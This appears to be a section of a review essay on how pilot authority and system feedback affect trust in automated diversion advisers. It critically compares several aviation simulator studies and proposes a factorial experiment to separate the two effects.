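### Four combinations of authority and feedback

In the table below, "pilot decides" means the pilot is in the loop, and "system decides" means the diversion goes ahead without approval. Each cell gives the level of trust that three of the views predict if the adviser is equally reliable throughout.

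| | Rich feedback | Poor feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot decides | Control view: high. Predictability view: high. Reliability view: follows the adviser's record. | Control view: high. Predictability view: low. Reliability view: follows whatever part of the record pilots can see. |
| System decides | Control view: low. Predictability view: high. Reliability view: follows the adviser's record. | Control view: low. Predictability view: low. Reliability view: follows whatever part of the record pilots can see. |

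The control and predictability views agree about the top left and bottom right cells, so a study that compares only those two cannot tell them apart. They disagree about an adviser that explains little but waits for approval, and about one that explains everything but acts by itself. The reliability view predicts equal trust in all four cells, as long as pilots learn how each recommendation turned out. (The calibration view predicts no particular level of trust.)

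Invented scores on a seven-point trust scale show how misleading the corner-to-corner comparison can be.

| | Rich feedback | Poor feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot decides | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| System decides | 5.2 | 3.4 |

Rich feedback adds 1.0 points when the pilot decides and 1.8 when the system does, an average of 1.4. Letting the pilot decide adds 0.4 points with rich feedback and 1.2 with poor feedback, an average of 0.8. A study that compared only pilots who decide and get rich feedback with pilots who do neither would find a difference of 2.2 points, the sum of the two averages. That difference might be credited entirely to the pilot's involvement, although feedback produced almost two thirds of it.

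Some of the experiments already described help separate the effects of feedback and involvement. NASA's planner displays raised trust, and Le Goff's messages raised acceptance, without giving anyone more authority. The US Army varied authority instead and found that a voluntary handoff mattered most.

### Studies that change several things at once

NASA also built a larger package around the planner, based on three principles: the pilot directs the automation, the automation shows its reasoning, and communication goes both ways. Four dispatchers and two pilots tried an early version at a ground station. With the package, they had more confidence in the planner's recommendations but took longer to send revised flight plans to the aircraft.

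Twelve airline pilots later tested a cockpit version in a Boeing 737 simulator at the University of Iowa. Each flew three flights with the package and three without, and something went wrong about four minutes into each flight. Without the package, the planner listed four airports with no reasons, and pilots used paper checklists. With it, they saw a risk rating for each airport and the values behind it. They could also use sliders to change how much each factor counted and then request new recommendations. An electronic checklist showed which steps the automation would carry out.

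Cover, Reichlen and colleagues report in *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming* that the pilots generally favoured the tools and procedures. But pilots took almost exactly as long to resolve the problem with the package as without it, and their ratings of workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly. In the most severe events, four pilots accepted the planner's top recommendation with the package and six without it.

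Five of the twelve pilots never touched the sliders, and two more used them on only one flight. For those five, the package was mostly more information and a better checklist. If they liked it as much as the others did, that would be evidence for feedback, but only weak evidence, because pilots chose whether to use the sliders. A defender of the control view could also argue that having a slider reassures even a pilot who never moves it.

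The HAIKU project compared three versions of its diversion assistant, modelled on EASA's classes. Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, had six airline pilots work through a flight from Marseille to Munich in bad weather, using an interactive mock-up. Pilots began by ranking three goals: passenger comfort, airline profitability and their own mental comfort. The versions then differed in what they offered:

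- The decision support version (1B) proposed three routes that served the pilot's first goal.
- The cooperative version (2A) proposed a single route when the threat was minor, and otherwise worked like 1B.
- The collaborative version (2B) proposed two routes. One spread any losses evenly over the other two goals, and the other weighed those losses against the gain on the first.

The pilots rated 1B the most useful overall, followed by 2B and then 2A, although the researchers had expected each higher class of assistant to improve decisions. All three scored above 5 out of 10. The pilots liked having several options. Their trust averaged about 2.75 out of 5 and did not change after they had used the assistants.

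This is weak support for the control view. Although 1B leaves the most to the pilot, the pilot's authority hardly differed between the three versions, because in all of them the new route went into the flight computer only at the pilot's request. The versions did differ in the number of options they offered. Pilots decided fastest with 2A, and Hentati and colleagues suggest that they may have accepted a route they did not think was best because they had few alternatives. The trust result is even weaker evidence, because the questionnaire measures a person's general tendency to trust technology, which one session with a mock-up would hardly change. With only six pilots, the researchers did not test any of the differences for significance.

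### The same authority, but a different part in the reasoning

A pilot can have the final say and still feel left out of the decision. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) let 32 professional pilots make every diversion decision themselves, and varied when and how the system helped.

| Version | During normal flight | Once there is an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No support | A table of nearby airports with weather, runway and fuel data |
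| Recommendations | No support | The same table, with up to three recommended airports and criteria the pilot can edit |
| Continuous support | The table, with possible problems highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, but no recommendations |
| Both | The table, with possible problems highlighted | Recommendations |

Eight pilots used each version, flying alone in a simulated Airbus A320. They dealt with an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea, and the sudden closure of their destination airport, Hamburg. In the Hamburg case, the system recommended Hanover, which is close and has good ground connections. It did not account for the other flights bound for Hamburg, which would also be diverting to Hanover. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the information in its table.

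One of the eight baseline pilots chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic. Six did so with recommendations, four with continuous support and three with both. Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support can reduce over-reliance on recommendations, but their data support this only weakly. Comparing the group with recommendations alone directly to the group with both, using the same statistical test, gives a *p*-value of about 0.16, so the difference could easily be chance.

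Three of the eight pilots in the recommendations group ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. Only two pilots in the group thought of the traffic, and both were among those three. All eight had the same authority, so authority alone was not enough to make them consider the traffic.

Feedback such as the highlights can also steer a decision without recommending anything. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many pilots found this hard to ignore even though they considered the runway perfectly usable. One said the red had made him look more closely at Hanover.

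Continuous support seems to have saved time when pilots could prepare. During the flight over the sea, many pilots with both kinds of support had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened. When the passenger fell ill, the recommendation confirmed their plan. They decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots who had only recommendations and had to check them first, though the difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.073).

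The experiment did not include a trust scale, but the follow-up interviews help explain why pilots may distrust advice they are free to refuse. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Those who rejected them felt that recommendations took pilots out of the decision. All the pilots accepted the highlights. The two-by-two table doesn't show this difference because it records only who has the final say, without showing who did the thinking.

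Pilots also wanted a different kind of explanation from the one designers usually provide. Three wondered why the system recommended a particular airport, while seventeen asked exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the fuel remaining at the destination included the final reserve. Zhang and colleagues sum up the pilots' question as "How does the information fit my intention?" A pilot counting on 40 minutes of fuel needs to know what those 40 minutes include, and a description of the algorithm would not help with that.

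Five pilots valued being able to edit the system's criteria, but some pilots relaxed the criteria until the system recommended the airport they already preferred. They then treated the recommendation as confirmation, though they had learned nothing new about the airport. Editing was most useful to a pilot who could not get the system to recommend the airport he preferred and so reconsidered his choice.

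*Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study from the same research group, found that pilots resist judging an AI system during an emergency. Three experienced pilots discussed two simple prototypes, one that highlighted possible problems at each airport and one that ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set. The pilots wanted the system's trustworthiness guaranteed in advance. One said that if he had to worry about what the system might have missed, he would not use it, because it would occupy him more than making the decision himself.

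This is a problem for the calibration view, since a confidence display requires pilots to make that judgement at that moment. But the airline pilots in the study also said they never trust anything blindly and always check it. The two attitudes are compatible if checking the data is different from judging the AI. All three wanted to know where the system got its information, but none was interested in how it works internally. One suggested links to the original sources, preferably documents pilots already use.

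The ranking prototype gave pilots more control because they chose the criteria and ranked them by importance, but they seemed to prefer the hints. Three people's reactions to a prototype are limited evidence, and Storath and colleagues present their findings as preliminary.

### Changing who acts, and changing how often the system is right

It is difficult to vary an automated system's authority without also changing its capability, because a system that acts without the pilot usually has to be more capable. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues faced this problem in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. Their 28 participants, none of them pilots, sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and identified ships along a coast. Some ships were armed and damaged the aircraft if it came within range.

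One autopilot flew a fixed search pattern, so participants had to steer it around the armed ships. The other automatically recalculated its path to stay outside each ship's range, changing the planned course as little as possible. Participants used both autopilots, with few ships and with many.

With few ships, the aircraft suffered almost no damage whether participants or the autopilot steered around them. With many ships, it suffered less damage when the autopilot avoided them, but missions took longer. Participants also seemed to know less about what was going on when the autopilot did this. With many ships, 44.4% answered a question about the situation correctly, compared with 70.3% when they had to steer themselves.

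That comparison is weaker than it looks because the questions differed between the autopilots. In the busy condition, one question with the simpler autopilot was how many red targets had appeared. With the other autopilot, participants had to say which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships, which may be harder to remember.

Occasionally there were so many ships that the avoidance method found no safe path. The autopilot then flew into range without warning, and participants who did not take over suffered damage. They looked at the control station just as much with this autopilot as with the other, so looking at the screen was evidently not enough for them to notice the failure.

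Participants who experienced such a failure said they trusted the autopilot less afterwards. Most said they would trust it in real life with general navigation but not close to enemy ships. However, Agbeyibor and colleagues gave the trust questionnaire only once, after the last mission, so the scores do not show which autopilot people trusted more. Even if they did, a higher score for the second autopilot could be due to its better performance as easily as to its independence.

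By contrast, Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, kept the pilot's authority and the display the same and changed how often the system was right. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed wingmen against enemy air defences. A tablet combined the wingmen's sensor data into a confidence score for each of five possible targets, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score by opening the data from each wingman. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

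Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the missions. Trust averaged 3.82 in missions where the recommendations were accurate throughout or at first, and 2.37 in missions where they were wrong throughout or at first. Neither authority nor the design of the display can explain this large difference. Scielzo and Lin add that early accuracy seemed to set the level of trust for the rest of the mission. This finding needs checking, because the paper gives two conflicting accounts of when the recommendations were accurate in two of the four missions. Both researchers work for CAE, which funded the study.

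The result supports the reliability view, but it also depended on feedback. Without the reports, participants often would not have known they had attacked a decoy.

The next table shows what each comparison changed.

| Comparison | Pilot's or operator's authority | Feedback | What else changed | Result for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's planner with three displays | Same | Poor to rich | Little | Rose |
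| NASA's package | Slightly more with the package | Poor to rich | Checklists | Pilots favoured the package |
| Hentati and colleagues | Nearly the same | Similar | Number of options | No change |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same | Different in kind and timing | When pilots began to plan | Not measured |
| Agbeyibor and colleagues | Had to intervene, or could | Poor | The autopilot's ability | Not compared |
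| Scielzo and Lin | Same | Same display | Accuracy | Rose with accuracy |

The evidence for feedback is cleaner than the evidence for involvement, because NASA's planner test changed little besides feedback. This does not mean that feedback has the larger effect. No researchers in these six comparisons took away only the pilots' authority and then measured their trust.

### When involvement costs more than it gives

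Involvement takes time, which matters most when a decision is urgent. In the earlier example, checking an adviser's proposals cut failures from 5.0% of cases to 3.9%. If checking also delayed landings enough to cause failures in another 1.1% of cases, it would have no net benefit. The pilots in the diversion experiment seem to have made a similar trade-off. When a passenger was having a heart attack, most of those with AI support considered only the first airport in the table. They took their time when the problem was the closure of Hamburg.

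Pilots also worry about having to help the automation when they are already busy. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed three test pilots and a former airline pilot. The pilots mentioned trustworthiness less often than their other reservations. They were more concerned that an AI system would not keep up when a flight stopped going to plan, and that they would then have to dismiss unsuitable alerts or enter information by hand. Earl Wiener called this "clumsy automation", meaning automation that saves work when there is little to do but adds work when there is a lot.

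One of the four also wanted to be involved before his aircraft did anything automatically. That is reasonable for one diversion, but involving a pilot before every automatic action would create the extra workload the group feared.

The conflict is sharpest when one pilot commands several aircraft. Suppose each uncrewed wingman needs an approval every two minutes on average, and each approval takes the pilot 20 seconds on average. One wingman then takes up a sixth of the pilot's time. If requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the pilot gets to a request as 20*n* / (6 − *n*) seconds, where *n* is the number of wingmen.

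| Wingmen | Share of the pilot's time | Average wait before the pilot looks at a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 33% | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 83% | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The waits become a problem well before the pilot runs out of time. With four wingmen, the pilot still has a third of their time free, but an aircraft under threat would wait an average of 40 seconds for permission to turn away. A pilot who also has to fly a fighter would face waits this long with fewer wingmen. Scielzo and Lin tried to measure the effect of workload by making some of the fishing boats hostile, but concluded that this may not have been demanding enough.

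Richer feedback might not help, because it could add to the 20 seconds. It would make more sense for the pilot to set goals and limits in advance, approve only the few decisions that can wait, and stay on the loop for the rest. If trust depends on approving each action, pilots will trust such a system less in the situations where they most need it.

Pilots could also be involved during a quieter part of the flight, which continuous support attempts to do. It also lets them get to know the system, which they could not do if they used it only in emergencies. One pilot interviewed in 2022 had experienced only four or five diversions in twelve years. But earlier preparation does not always fit the situation pilots later face. In the engine failure case, the aircraft moved during the several minutes pilots spent securing the engine, so they had to get their bearings again. In the Hamburg case,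 most had prepared for an urgent landing but needed a convenient airport near their destination.

### An experiment that would separate the two

None of these studies varies pilots' authority and the system's feedback separately. An experiment that did would test all four combinations of two levels of authority and two displays, with the adviser making the same recommendations and the same mistakes in each. At one level of authority, the simulator would change the route only after the pilot approved the change. At the other, it would change the route by itself, after about as long as pilots usually take to decide, and the pilot could not stop it. The rich display would show the adviser's reasons, its confidence and the closest alternative, while the poor one would show only the airport and the route. Pilots would learn how every diversion turned out in all four combinations, so that the rich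 display would not also give them a better view of the adviser's reliability.

Pilots would rate their trust after each combination, but the researchers should also check whether pilots notice the adviser's mistakes. Pilots without a veto cannot reject a bad airport, so every pilot could have a button to register disagreement. In the two combinations where the system decides, the button would only record the objection. It might still make pilots feel involved, so the researchers would have to tell them plainly what it was for.

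If every pilot in the experiment tried all four combinations, and each pilot's scores correlated at about 0.5, around 18 pilots would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of half a standard deviation from either authority or feedback. It would take about 65 pilots to find out whether feedback matters more when the pilot has no veto, assuming a difference of the same size. At the €150 that Zhang and colleagues paid for a 90-minute session, 65 pilots would cost just under €10,000, or more if four combinations took longer, though recruiting them would probably be harder than paying them.

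Pilots who had seen the adviser's reasons in one combination would remember them in the next, so the order would have to vary, and each combination might need an adviser with a different name. Pilots may also want to approve everything when they have time to spare but welcome a system that acts on its own in an emergency on board, so the whole experiment would be worth running under both conditions.
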